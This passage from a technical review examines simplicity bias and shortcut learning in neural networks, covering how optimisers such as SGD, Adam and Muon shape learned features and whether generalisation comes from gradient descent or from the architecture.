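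The group trained six fully connected networks on 40,000 examples. For each network, they tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight penalty, and chose the best using separate data. Test accuracy ranged from 94.0% to 94.9%. Randomising the slabs barely changed it, but randomising the linear coordinate reduced it to about 50%. Networks trained on the slabs alone reached 100% with the same number of examples.

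Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, well above what the linear coordinate allows. The networks had therefore memorised most of the ambiguous examples, even though they could have classified them correctly using any of the 49 slabs. This behaviour adds about five percentage points of error here, whereas in the theorem by Nakkiran and colleagues it was the best possible outcome because the other coordinates were uninformative.

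Combining several networks did not help. In a noisier version, where the linear coordinate allows only 75% accuracy, an ensemble of ten networks also stayed at 75%, because all ten made mistakes on the same examples.

A newer theorem covers a longer period of training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study data whose label is the XOR of two coordinates. A third coordinate, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. They train both layers of a ReLU network with the logistic loss for roughly as many steps as it takes to learn XOR without a shortcut. If λ shrinks faster than 1/log d, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut matches the label and 0% on those where it doesn't.

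The shortcut weight grows first, for much the same reason as the linear weight in the slab theorem. Once the network classifies most examples confidently, their gradients become exponentially small, leaving little gradient for learning XOR.

The outcome can change when λ stays constant. The examples that the shortcut gets wrong then have large losses, which push the shortcut weight back down and the XOR weights up. In simulations with 100 coordinates and a large enough λ, some neurons began to learn XOR after about 500 steps while others kept the shortcut, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. LaBonte and Muthukumar have a proof only for a simplified model with one neuron, in which the XOR weight initially grows at the rate

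$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This is about 0.40 if the shortcut fails on 10% of examples and 0.09 if it fails on 1%. The rarer the counterexamples, the longer the network takes to learn the better rule.

### Does simplicity bias explain good predictions?

Before 2020, most work on simplicity bias presented it as a reason large networks predict well. Shah and colleagues object that this work covered only settings where every predictive feature is simple. The theorems on linearly separable data are an example.

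There is good evidence that the bias helps networks avoid pure memorisation. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which networks with a built-in preference for simple functions did better on image tasks, though they argue that its role varies between image tasks. Paren (2026) gives a particularly clear example in *Sometimes less is more*, training a fully connected network and a transformer on parities of 8 hidden bits out of 16. After training on 8,000 of the 65,536 possible inputs, both networks predicted the rest correctly. Many other functions fit the same 8,000 labels, but both networks learned the parity.

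These results are consistent with the slab experiments. Paren's networks could either learn a rule or memorise the labels, whereas the slab networks could learn any of several rules that all apply to new data. A bias towards simplicity can help a network learn a rule instead of memorising, and still lead it to the worse rule when several are available. Shah and colleagues have shown that the latter happens, but mostly on data they designed for the purpose. They only hypothesise that the spurious features in real data tend to be the simple ones.

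### How more data can change the preferred feature

The description-length account by Marty and colleagues predicts when a network should give up a simple feature for a better one. If a rule takes L bits and each label then takes ℓ more on average, the total for N examples is L + Nℓ, so the complex rule gives the shorter description when N exceeds

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{\ell_{\text{simple}} - \ell_{\text{complex}}}$$

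In one experiment, a network has to decide whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. The digit's shape always determines the label, while its colour matches the label in 75% of the images. Describing a label when the colour is known still takes 0.81 bits on average. If the shape rule took 1,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule, the switch from colour to shape should come at about 1,230 examples. If the colour matched only 60% of the labels, the switch should come earlier, at about 1,030.

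To estimate the real description lengths, the group trained networks on one feature at a time with growing training sets and added up the extra loss on new examples before each network had fully learned the feature. They then trained new networks on the complete images and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled each feature among the test images. These networks relied on colour when the training set was small and on shape when it was large.

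In another experiment, more data made the network rely less on shape. The group flipped 15% of the labels, so shape alone could predict at most 85% of them. Colour encoded the label one way in half of the images and the opposite way in the other half, so it was useless by itself. A column of pixels at the edge of each image showed one of 100 patterns, and each pattern indicated which encoding applied. A network that memorised the patterns could combine them with colour to predict every training label, but it would fail if the patterns changed. Networks relied most on shape at intermediate training-set sizes and on the patterns when they had more data, so a smaller training set can protect a network from a complicated spurious feature.

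Across all the settings tested, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The real networks changed gradually, using both features for a while, whereas the ideal compressor switches all at once. The experiments used only small fully connected networks, and the theory compares rules that use completely separate features.

In this theory, a feature is simple if the network learns it from few examples. The theory therefore predicts the outcome of a competition between features from how quickly networks learn each one alone, but it does not explain why networks learn some features faster than others.

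The account may be consistent with the noisy linear coordinate. That coordinate leaves 10% of the labels undetermined, or 0.1 bits per example, so over 40,000 examples the slabs could save at most 4,000 bits. If a seven-slab rule takes more bits than that to describe, an ideal compressor would keep the linear coordinate too, and would switch to the slabs only with a larger training set. Shah and colleagues used a single training-set size, so their result does not test this prediction.

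Paren's experiments with two competing parities fit the prediction. One parity had 8 bits and matched 85% of the labels, while the size and reliability of the other varied. With at least 80,000 examples, both kinds of network learned to use the more reliable parity in every case, even when it was larger.

More data did not always have this effect. Paren combined five simple parities that were right 60% of the time with one that was always right. When the reliable parity had 14 bits, neither kind of network learned to use it from 8,000 examples. With a new batch of examples at every step, the fully connected networks improved, but the transformers often did worse. In related experiments with a single parity, more varied data slowed the transformers' training so much that they could not fit the training set in the steps available, an optimisation difficulty that description length does not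 account for.

A similar change can happen within one training run. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that networks trained on coloured digits in two classes learn colour quickly at the start and that shape becomes dominant only later.

### Low frequencies in images of textures

Experiments on real images also provide evidence that the bias can lower accuracy on ordinary test data. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that depend on fine, repeated patterns, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They split each image into waves and removed the lowest frequencies, which mostly encode shading and other background variation. They varied how many frequencies they removed, each time training a new network on the altered images and testing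 it on images altered in the same way.

Removing information from the images improved accuracy by up to 10%. On tissue samples, for example, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 84% to 88%. Networks trained on the complete images depended heavily on a few of the lowest frequencies, even though the higher ones allowed better predictions. The gain was only 0.6% on CIFAR-10, where the shapes of objects matter more, which suggests that the problem depends strongly on the task.

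Removing the simple competing feature may not fully explain the improvement. Low frequencies account for most of the variation in brightness, and the group rescaled each altered dataset to a standard range of variation. Rescaling after the low frequencies were removed therefore amplified the remaining fine detail in the network's input. The experiments do not separate these two effects.

The networks' dependence on low frequencies also made them fragile. Artificial fog, which mainly changes low frequencies, lowered accuracy on the texture tasks by as much as 70%, and training without those frequencies recovered up to 40%. For blur, which damages fine detail, the same training helped in some cases and hurt in others. With satellite images and pictures of galaxies, removing low frequencies lowered accuracy on uncorrupted images by about 1% but raised average accuracy on corrupted ones by 3%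 to 7%.

Şirin and colleagues also tested large pretrained models by training only a final linear layer on top of them. On images of ground surfaces, removing low frequencies raised the accuracy of DinoV2 (86 million parameters) by up to 1.5%. It made little difference at first to DinoV3 (840 million parameters), which depended less on the lowest frequencies. CLIP's accuracy fell sharply because the model relied on the low frequencies and could not make up for their loss with finer detail.

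## How the choice of optimiser changes the boundary

Most of the results so far concern gradient descent, with or without random batches. Many networks are trained with Adam instead, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. On some data, this rescaling alone turns a straight decision boundary into a bent one.

### Gradient descent, sign descent and Adam

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to a single weight w, and η the learning rate. The three update rules are

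$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,G, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(G), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{M}{\sqrt{V}}$$

for gradient descent, sign descent and Adam. M is a running average of recent values of G, and V is a running average of G². Two settings, β₁ and β₂, control how far back the averages reach, and typical values are 0.9 and 0.999. If both are zero, M/√V equals G/|G|, so Adam becomes sign descent. Adam's first step is a sign step whatever the settings.

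Suppose the gradient is −1 for one weight and −0.01 for another. Gradient descent moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second, while sign descent moves both equally. Adam behaves like sign descent as long as each gradient keeps its sign and size from step to step. In the slab theorem, the slab weight hardly grows because its gradient is close to zero. Sign descent and Adam remove that disadvantage by dividing by the gradient's size, provided the small gradient points consistently in one direction.

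### Three clusters with a bent best boundary

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) designed a dataset on which different optimisers lead to different boundaries. In one version, rescaled to give round numbers, half of the examples are negative and form a cluster around (−5, 0). The positive examples are split equally between clusters around (3, 4) and (3, −4). Each cluster is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in both directions.

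The best boundary is close to 2x₁ + |x₂| = 0, a wedge with its tip at the origin that opens towards the negative cluster. It passes about 4.5 from each of the three cluster centres. The vertical line x₁ = 0 also separates the centres, but it passes only 3 from the positive ones, so it misclassifies more of the positive examples.

The theorems concern a two-layer ReLU network without biases, whose output weights are fixed at +1 or −1. The training data are unlimited, and the loss is the linear loss −y f(x). The two rules then give different results:

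- Under gradient flow, every neuron turns towards (1, 0) if its output weight is positive and towards (−1, 0) if it is negative. The boundary is the vertical line.
- Under sign descent from tiny starting weights, neurons with positive output weights turn towards (1, 1) or (1, −1), depending on whether they start above or below the horizontal axis. Those with negative output weights turn towards (−1, 0).

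In a wide network, sign descent therefore produces a function proportional to

$$\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) - 2\max(0,\, -x_1)$$

Its boundary is 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0, which is close to the best one.

The case without noise, where every example sits exactly at a cluster centre, shows how the rules separate. Take a neuron with a positive output weight that starts out pointing up and to the left, at 120 degrees to the horizontal axis. It is active on (3, 4) and (−5, 0) but not on (3, −4). As in early alignment, it moves along the average of yx over its active examples, which is

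$$\tfrac14(3,4) - \tfrac12(-5,0) = (3.25,\; 1)$$

Gradient descent follows the vector (3.25, 1), so the neuron also becomes active on (3, −4). The vertical contributions of the two positive clusters then cancel, and the neuron grows only along the horizontal axis. Sign descent replaces (3.25, 1) with (1, 1). A neuron pointing in that direction stays inactive on (3, −4), so its next average is (0.75, 1). The signs of that average are again (1, 1), so the neuron remains specialised in one of the positive clusters.

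Without noise, gradient descent also keeps some specialised neurons. According to the formulas of Vasudeva and colleagues, 30% of the neurons with positive output weights stay off the axis under gradient descent in this example, compared with 59% under sign descent or Adam with β₁ and β₂ close to 1. Noise increases the contrast because, with noise, each neuron is active on at least part of both positive clusters, which pulls it towards the axis under gradient descent.

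The gradient-flow theorem is wrong as published. It covers every noise level up to σ = 5 in these units, however small, but according to the paper's own gradient formula, some neurons in this example stay off the axis once σ falls below about 0.73. One step of the proof mistakenly uses the lowest value of a bell curve on an interval as if it were the highest. The main simulation used a noise level equivalent to σ = 1.33, for which the formula predicts a straight boundary.

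### How much depends on the linear loss

Under the linear loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output is the same however well the network fits an example. The equation for early alignment therefore holds throughout training instead of only at the start, so the theorems effectively describe an early phase extended indefinitely. Neurons never interact, and their weights grow without limit.

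Assuming a linear loss probably favours the straight boundary. Under the logistic loss, the horizontal gradient fades once the network fits most examples. The largest remaining errors then come mainly from positive examples to the left of the vertical line, and bending the boundary would correct many of them. Gradient descent could therefore learn to use the second coordinate late in training, which cannot happen under the linear loss.

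Existing theory about the late phase of training doesn't predict which boundary each optimiser reaches. Vasudeva and colleagues note that in a version of the data that a straight line can separate, both the straight and the bent classifier satisfy the first-order conditions for the largest margin. This is true for both the margin associated with gradient descent and the one associated with sign descent.

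The conditions on the noise are also restrictive. In the example, the sign-descent theorem requires σ to be between about 2.7 and 5, while a separate theorem that the bent boundary is more accurate requires σ to be at most 2.5. No noise level satisfies both, but the combined conclusion, that sign descent learns a more accurate boundary, seems to hold more widely than the proofs show. At σ = 2.67, for instance, the vertical line misclassifies 8.0% of inputs and the boundary learned by sign descent misclassifies at most 6.9%.

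To test less artificial conditions, the group trained networks of 1,000 neurons on 5,000 examples with two-class cross-entropy (logistic loss), still keeping the output weights fixed. Gradient descent again produced a nearly straight boundary and Adam a bent one. At similar training loss, Adam's test accuracy was 0.32 percentage points higher, or 0.60 points higher with the clusters closer together. Adam's lead was 0.20 points with 18 extra coordinates of pure noise, and 0.52 and 0.62 points in two runs with 98.

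These differences are small partly because a straight line already does well. In the main simulation with unlimited data, a vertical boundary misclassifies about 0.6% of inputs. Adam's accuracy was 0.55 percentage points higher than gradient descent's, so it avoided about nine-tenths of those errors. The finite-sample runs show that the contrast does not require the linear loss or unlimited data. They do not establish that gradient descent's boundary would stay straight no matter how long training continued.

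### Tasks with a misleading feature

The differences were much larger on tasks where a simple feature predicts the label in the training data but not in the test data. In the first task, networks had to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and 2s. In training, every 0 had a red patch in the corner and every 1 or 2 had a green one. The test images had these colours swapped.

The second task joined digits to photographs, as Shah and colleagues did, but the digit matched the label in only 95% of training images. "Worst-group accuracy" is the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and digit.

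In the third task, the inputs were strings of 50 bits, each +1 or −1. The label was the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₈, and one other bit matched the label in 90% of cases.

| Task | Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a colour patch | Accuracy with colours swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digits with a colour patch | Agreement with a linear model | 95.5% | 84% |
| Digits joined to photographs | Worst-group accuracy | 0.8% | 14.2% |
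| Digits joined to photographs | Worst-group accuracy after refitting the last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Bit strings | Test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |

Vasudeva and colleagues use agreement with a linear model to show that Adam's boundary is less linear, but the agreement rate adds little information beyond the accuracies. With two classes, the numbers in the table are possible only if the linear model scored about 70%, so nearly all of the disagreements must be images that the Adam network classified correctly and the linear model did not.

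On the joined images, Adam's worst-group accuracy of 14.2% is still far below chance, so its network mostly relied on the digit too. When the digit matched the label in 99% of training images, SGD scored 0.0% and Adam 0.2%. Refitting only the last layer on balanced data raised these scores to 60.4% for SGD and 71.4% for Adam. Adam's hidden layers had therefore encoded more about the vehicles than its original output layer used.

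On the bit strings, the gap depends on the starting weights. The table gives the setting in which SGD did worst. With three other ways of choosing the starting weights, SGD scored between 95.0% and 96.1% and Adam between 97.3% and 98.1%. Both optimisers learned the misleading bit early in training. Adam's network then largely stopped relying on it, while SGD's network kept using it and slowly learned part of the true rule. At least on this task, Adam affected what the network finally relied on more than what it learned first.

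The group also fine-tuned pretrained networks on four standard benchmarks with misleading features. On the two image benchmarks, Adam's lead over SGD in worst-group accuracy was only 1.5 and 0.6 points, within the variation between runs. On the two text benchmarks, it was 13 and 26 points. On the second text benchmark, where the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, SGD's average accuracy was also 11 points lower. SGD may have trained that language model less well, which would produce a gap even if the two optimisers had the same simplicity bias.

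### Why Adam did not help on the slabs

By contrast, Adam did not help in the slab experiments from 2020. After Shah and colleagues randomised the simplest coordinate, the AUC was between 0.495 and 0.502 for every combination of three optimisers (SGD, Adam and its close relative RMSProp), four activation functions and two datasets.

One difference is that the simplest coordinate in those datasets separates the classes perfectly, whereas a straight line always leaves some errors in the three-cluster data. Once a network relies on that coordinate, it has no errors left to correct using the slabs. The results on the joined images fit this explanation, since Adam's lead in worst-group accuracy almost disappeared when the digit became more reliable. The 2020 experiment with an unreliable linear coordinate would have been a closer comparison, but it used SGD.

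The datasets also differ in orientation, because Shah and colleagues rotated the slab data at random. Rotation affects plain gradient descent only through the random start, but it can remove the advantage of sign descent. Suppose the gradient has size 10 along a strong feature and 1 along a weak one. If each feature is a separate coordinate, sign descent moves equally far along both. After a 45-degree rotation, the gradient's coordinates are about 6.4 and 7.8, so the sign step is (1, 1), which points exactly along the strong feature and has no component along the weak one.

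*Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) proves this dependence for a simplified transformer that learns facts about subjects and their relations. Rotating the word vectors does not change the order in which gradient flow learns two kinds of information. Under sign descent, different choices of perpendicular vectors can produce a long delay between the two, no delay, or the reverse order. It is unclear how much of the disagreement about Adam comes from rotation and how much from the reliability of the simple feature.

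### Muon learns strong and weak patterns together

Muon is a newer optimiser that developers have used to train large language models, including DeepSeek-V4. It treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. Any gradient matrix G can be written as USVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are directions and the diagonal of S contains their strengths, the singular values. Muon approximately replaces every non-zero strength with 1:

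$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,UV^{\top}$$

Muon averages gradients over time, then approximately replaces the averaged matrix, whose singular value decomposition is UΣVᵀ, with UVᵀ. This makes the update about equally large in every singular direction, just as sign descent makes it equally large for every weight. Unlike sign descent, Muon is unaffected by rotating the data. Theorists usually study spectral descent, which omits the averaging and computes UVᵀ exactly.

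Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare spectral descent with gradient descent on a two-layer linear network, using a result from earlier work on Muon. They assume uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and tiny starting weights aligned with the patterns in the data. If s is the strength of a pattern linking inputs to labels, the network's learned strength a follows

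$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a) \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{da}{dt} = 2\sqrt{a}\;\;\text{until } a = s$$

The first equation is for gradient flow and the second for spectral descent. Take two patterns with strengths 4 and 1, both starting at a = 10⁻⁶. Gradient flow has learned half of the stronger pattern by time 1.9, when the weaker one is still below 10⁻⁴. It doesn't learn half of the weaker one until time 6.9. Under spectral descent, both patterns reach 1 at time 1, which completes the weaker one, and the stronger one reaches 4 at time 2. Spectral descent therefore avoids the saddle points where gradient descent pauses between patterns. They also proved that spectral descent learns all the heads of a simplified attention layer at once, while gradient descent learns them one at a time.

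Two other analyses agree. *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) finds that Muon drives every label-relevant direction to the same strength, whereas gradient descent strengthens them unequally and drops those below a threshold. *Muon Learns Facts Better* finds that gradient flow takes longer to learn one kind of information than the other, by a factor of order √(S/R) for S subjects and R relations. With 10,000 subjects and 100 relations, the factor is of order 10. Under spectral descent, this factor does not grow with S or R.

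### When learning everything at once does harm

Vasudeva and colleagues caution that richer features are not always better, since simplicity bias can improve accuracy on new data from the same source. Dragutinović and colleagues dispute the view that optimisers with less simplicity bias cope better with misleading features. They added a bright pixel to MNIST digits, at a different position for each digit class, and trained a convolutional network with SGD or Muon. On test images where the pixel and digit conflicted, the SGD network mostly classified by the digit and the Muon network mostly by the pixel.

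The group compared the highest accuracy each network reached, at any point in training, when tested on digits without the pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright. A faint pixel is a weaker pattern than the digit, so SGD learns the digit first, while Muon learns both from the start. A bright pixel is the stronger pattern, so SGD learns the misleading pixel first. This dependence on brightness may also explain the apparent conflict with the colour-patch experiment, in which the misleading feature was easy to learn.

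Learning everything at once can also prevent a network from finding a rule that several tasks share. In one experiment, a linear network had to translate four symbols from any of seven input formats into any of seven output formats through a shared layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. The network trained with SGD also produced correct outputs for the other 35, and its shared layer had a rank of about 4, the minimum the task requires. The network trained with spectral descent fitted the training combinations equally well but failed on the rest, and its shared layer had a much higher effective rank.

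The group found a similar difference in a small transformer that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. With SGD, the transformer predicted sequences with the unseen step −2 almost as well as those with step 2, but with Muon it did poorly on the step −2 sequences. Controlling the order in which the weights learned helped Muon, but presenting the training data in a planned order did not. All of these networks are small, and the same comparison is difficult at scale because, as the group points out, nobody yet knows how to train large language models stably with SGD.

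### Small batches bring back part of the order

Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, argue that Muon loses its simplicity bias only when each step uses the whole training set. Small batches add noise to the gradient, and the average sign of a noisy number depends on its size. If a is the true gradient and the noise ξ is Gaussian with standard deviation s, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{sign}(a + \xi)\bigr] = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{a}{s\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{a}{s}$$

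when a is much smaller than s. With s = 1, gradients of 0.1 and 0.01 have average signs of about 0.080 and 0.008. The tenfold difference that the sign removed has returned, so stronger patterns again grow faster. The argument works for many other kinds of symmetric noise, including some with infinite variance.

For linear networks with L layers, they derive the average dynamics

$$\frac{da}{dt} = a^{1-1/L}\,(s_i - a)$$

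where sᵢ is the strength of pattern i. With two layers, stronger patterns finish earlier but without the long pauses typical of gradient descent. As L grows, the equation approaches the one for gradient flow in a two-layer network, apart from a constant factor in time. The derivation assumes noise that is equally strong in every direction and shrinks with the loss, whereas noise from real batches is concentrated in a few directions. In experiments on vision and language models, smaller batches led to internal representations with a lower effective rank, as the theory predicts.

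The same averaging may explain why Adam's boundary was less bent when Vasudeva and colleagues repeated their three-cluster experiment with batches of 50 examples instead of the full training set. It was still more bent than SGD's. But batches do not always restore the simplicity bias. In the translation experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, spectral descent also used batches and still did not learn the shared rule.

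## Whether the bias comes from gradient descent or from the architecture

Changing the optimiser can change which features a network learns, but networks trained with any common optimiser predict new data much better than most functions that fit the same training set. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020) compared 13 ways of training one image network, 11 of them gradient-based and two that do not follow the gradient. All 13 trained networks did far better on new images than a linear model.

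This suggests that simplicity bias may come from the architecture (the arrangement of layers, connections and activation functions) rather than from gradient descent. Perhaps most settings of a standard network's weights already compute simple functions, so almost any method that fits the training data will end at one. Gradient descent would then mainly be a fast way to find a fit. In a common version of this explanation, called the volume hypothesis, the weight settings that fit the training data and predict new data well take up far more volume than those that fit it but predict new data badly.

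### From random weights to functions

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function. If we draw the weights at random, each function f has some probability P(f) before any training. This distribution is called the prior over functions.

Researchers can study this prior directly for functions of a few bits. A function of seven bits has 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 output bits describes it, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such functions. Even a single neuron without a bias term strongly favours some of them. If the neuron outputs 1 when its weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise, it outputs 0 on every input whenever all seven weights are negative. This has a probability of 1 in 128 if the weights are symmetric around zero, whereas picking uniformly from all the functions would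 give this one with a probability of only 1 in 2¹²⁸. In the *Supplementary Information* to their work on this prior, Mingard, Rees and colleagues describe a more general proof that every possible number of 1s in such a neuron's output string is equally likely.

In the main experiments of *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) drew 10⁸ random weight settings for a fully connected tanh network with 10 layers, each 40 neurons wide. They measured each function's complexity K by how well a Lempel-Ziv method compresses its output string. The function that copies the first input bit gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, and the one that copies the last bit gives a repeating 01. Both functions are simple because their strings follow a regular pattern, which most strings lack.

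Uniform sampling would practically never produce the same function twice in 10⁸ draws. The networks produced simple functions repeatedly, and the probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where a and b do not depend on f. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had reported this pattern in 2018 for ReLU networks, in which it hardly depended on how they drew the weights.

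Random networks can still often compute functions that are not very simple. About 2^K functions have complexity K, so if each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the number of functions and the probability of each cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. The prior is simple compared with uniform sampling, under which almost every function is complex.

### What happens with large weights

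ReLU networks keep nearly the same prior whatever the scale of the weights, which makes it hard to test whether the prior matters. With tanh networks, Mingard and colleagues could weaken the bias by increasing σ_w, the standard deviation of the random weights. At σ_w = 1, the network behaved much like a ReLU network. At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but there are so many complex functions that random weights usually produced a complex one.

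The group trained networks at both scales on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any training set of this size, and a learner that picks among them uniformly does no better than chance. The networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ_w = 8 on simple target functions, but both did poorly on very complex ones. With σ_w = 1, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target, while with σ_w = 8 it was typically more complex.

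They also discarded every trained function above a chosen level of complexity. This helped the uniform learner, whose error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity and rose steadily as they raised the limit. The limit made little difference to the σ_w = 1 network as long as it was no lower than the target's complexity. So a strong enough prior can replace an explicit limit on complexity.

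Larger networks showed a similar pattern. Fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images made more errors on new images as σ_w or the number of layers grew. When the group corrupted 25% or 50% of the MNIST labels, the difference between the two kinds of network shrank.

However, these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the prior, because the random weights that define it are also where SGD starts. Large starting weights interfere with the early alignment of neurons described above. A network with σ_w = 8 might therefore do worse because its prior is worse, because gradient descent works differently from that start, or both.

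### Predicting the result of SGD without SGD

A better test is to predict what SGD will learn from the prior alone. Suppose we draw weights at random and keep only those that fit a training set S. By Bayes' rule, a function that fits S then has probability P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit, and every other function has probability zero. Averaged over training sets of m examples, this is approximately

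$$P(f \mid m) \propto P(f)\,\bigl(1-\varepsilon(f)\bigr)^m$$

where ε(f) is the fraction of all inputs on which f is wrong. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has only a 0.12% chance of fitting 64 random examples. It can compete with the target only if random weights produce it about 850 times as often. If each extra bit of complexity halves the probability, it would have to be about ten bits simpler.

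Mingard and colleagues grouped functions by complexity and estimated the second factor from only the five most accurate functions at each level. For three targets and several training-set sizes, they compared the predicted distribution of complexity with the functions that SGD found from 1,000 random starts. The prediction captured the main trends for both values of σ_w, including how the learned functions concentrated around the target's complexity as the training set grew. Using either one or 50 functions per level gave similar predictions.

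In an earlier study, Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis (2021) compared the probability that SGD finds a particular function with that function's Bayesian probability. The two were close for several kinds of network trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews.

Both studies have limitations. The 2021 study calculated the Bayesian probabilities using infinitely wide networks, because sampling the weights of realistic networks until one fits the training data would take far too long. In the Boolean experiments, the group recorded the function SGD had learned when it first made no training errors. Gradient descent can keep increasing the margin long after that, so the comparison leaves out a phase in which gradient descent's own bias may be strongest.

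### Guess-and-check

The most direct test of the volume hypothesis, guess-and-check, uses no gradients. It keeps drawing random weights until the network classifies every training example correctly. This takes a great deal of computation, since random labels would match 16 two-class examples on average once in 65,536 draws and 32 examples once in 4.3 billion.

In *Loss landscape is all you need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues randomly guessed the weights of LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and used 2 to 32 training examples from pairs of classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some choices of weights fit such a training set but misclassify all 10,000 test images. Even so, the guessed networks were about as accurate on new images as networks trained by SGD, and wider ones seemed to do better.

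Chiang and colleagues made this comparison between networks with similar training loss, after normalising the weights. They acknowledged that SGD would have done much better without that step, because most guessed networks have a higher loss. For larger training sets, they used other gradient-free searches and found similar accuracy, but these searches do not sample weights by volume and so do not test the hypothesis directly.

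Peleg and Hein (2024) found in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the choice of starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage compared with guess-and-check. Weights between −1 and 1 are large for this network and produce large outputs. With such outputs, the logistic loss and its gradient are tiny as soon as the network classifies every training example correctly, so SGD practically stops. The scale of the weights does not affect guess-and-check, because multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by a positive number does not change the predicted labels.

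Peleg and Hein obtained 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 with guess-and-check, using 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and guess-and-check 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess-and-check hardly changed. When SGD started from guessed networks that already fitted the training data, it improved almost all of them.

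Guess-and-check's 82.8% is well above the 50% expected from random labels, so the architecture accounts for a good part of the accuracy on this easy task. But SGD reduced the error from about 17% to 4% by finding functions that random weights rarely produce.

### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet, using up to 32 training examples from MNIST and up to 24 from CIFAR-10. Wider networks trained by SGD classified new images more accurately. Width had almost no effect on the accuracy of guess-and-check or on the probability that a guess fits the training set. The benefit of width therefore came from SGD, which also found larger margins in wider networks.

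The earlier finding that guessed networks improve with width depended on how Chiang and colleagues normalised the loss. They divided the output by the product of the weight matrices' norms, which can greatly overestimate how steeply the output changes with the input, especially when the matrices have high rank. When Peleg and Hein used an estimate of the actual steepness instead, guessed networks with the same loss became less accurate as width increased.

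Adding layers made guess-and-check less accurate, and SGD either got worse too or stayed about the same. Peleg and Hein attribute this effect to the architecture. Fewer of the deeper random networks fit the training data, and they suggest this is because deeper networks produce more complex functions. Another possible reason is that very wide random ReLU networks become more likely to give every input the same label as layers are added, a tendency Mingard and colleagues note. Such functions are simple but cannot fit a training set with two classes. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth hurts with larger training sets, where deep networks often do well.

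Guess-and-check can be much worse than gradient descent. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* for the problem of recovering an unknown low-rank matrix from a limited number of linear measurements. The learner represents the matrix as a product of weight matrices, as a linear network does. In a product of two wide random matrices, each entry is a sum of many independent terms, so the entries approach independent Gaussian variables as the width grows. When guess-and-check fits 15 measurements of a 5-by-5 matrix, the other 10 of its 25 dimensions therefore stay as random as before.

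For a fixed error tolerance on the training data, as the width k grows, the chance that guess-and-check predicts new measurements well approaches that of a single random draw that ignores the data. With Gaussian weights, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. Gradient descent from small weights provably does well on a two-layer version of this problem, where it favours low-rank matrices.

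Greater depth helps guess-and-check, unlike greater width. The product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so if the unknown matrix also has rank one, guess-and-check fails with a probability of order 1/d for depth d. In experiments, gradient descent did well at all widths and depths with linear and tanh activations, while guess-and-check got worse with width and better with depth.

These results differ from Peleg and Hein's in both respects, probably because the data differ. In the matrix problem, each column is the network's output for an input that has nothing in common with the others, so a wide random network has no basis for predicting the rest from what it has fitted. Two pictures of a 7, by contrast, overlap, and a random network tends to treat similar pictures alike. Depth helps in the matrix problem because the bias towards rank one matches the target, but such a match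 isn't guaranteed with photographs.

### More examples reduce SGD's advantage

Experiments with guess-and-check use tiny training sets because larger ones are infeasible. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used a method from statistical physics to estimate the results of guess-and-check without running it. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1, so the volume of a set of networks is the number of networks in it. A random walk through these networks flips three to nine weights at a time, with a penalty that makes it less likely to move to combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. The method uses the accumulated penalties to estimate how many networks have each combination, including extremely rare ones.

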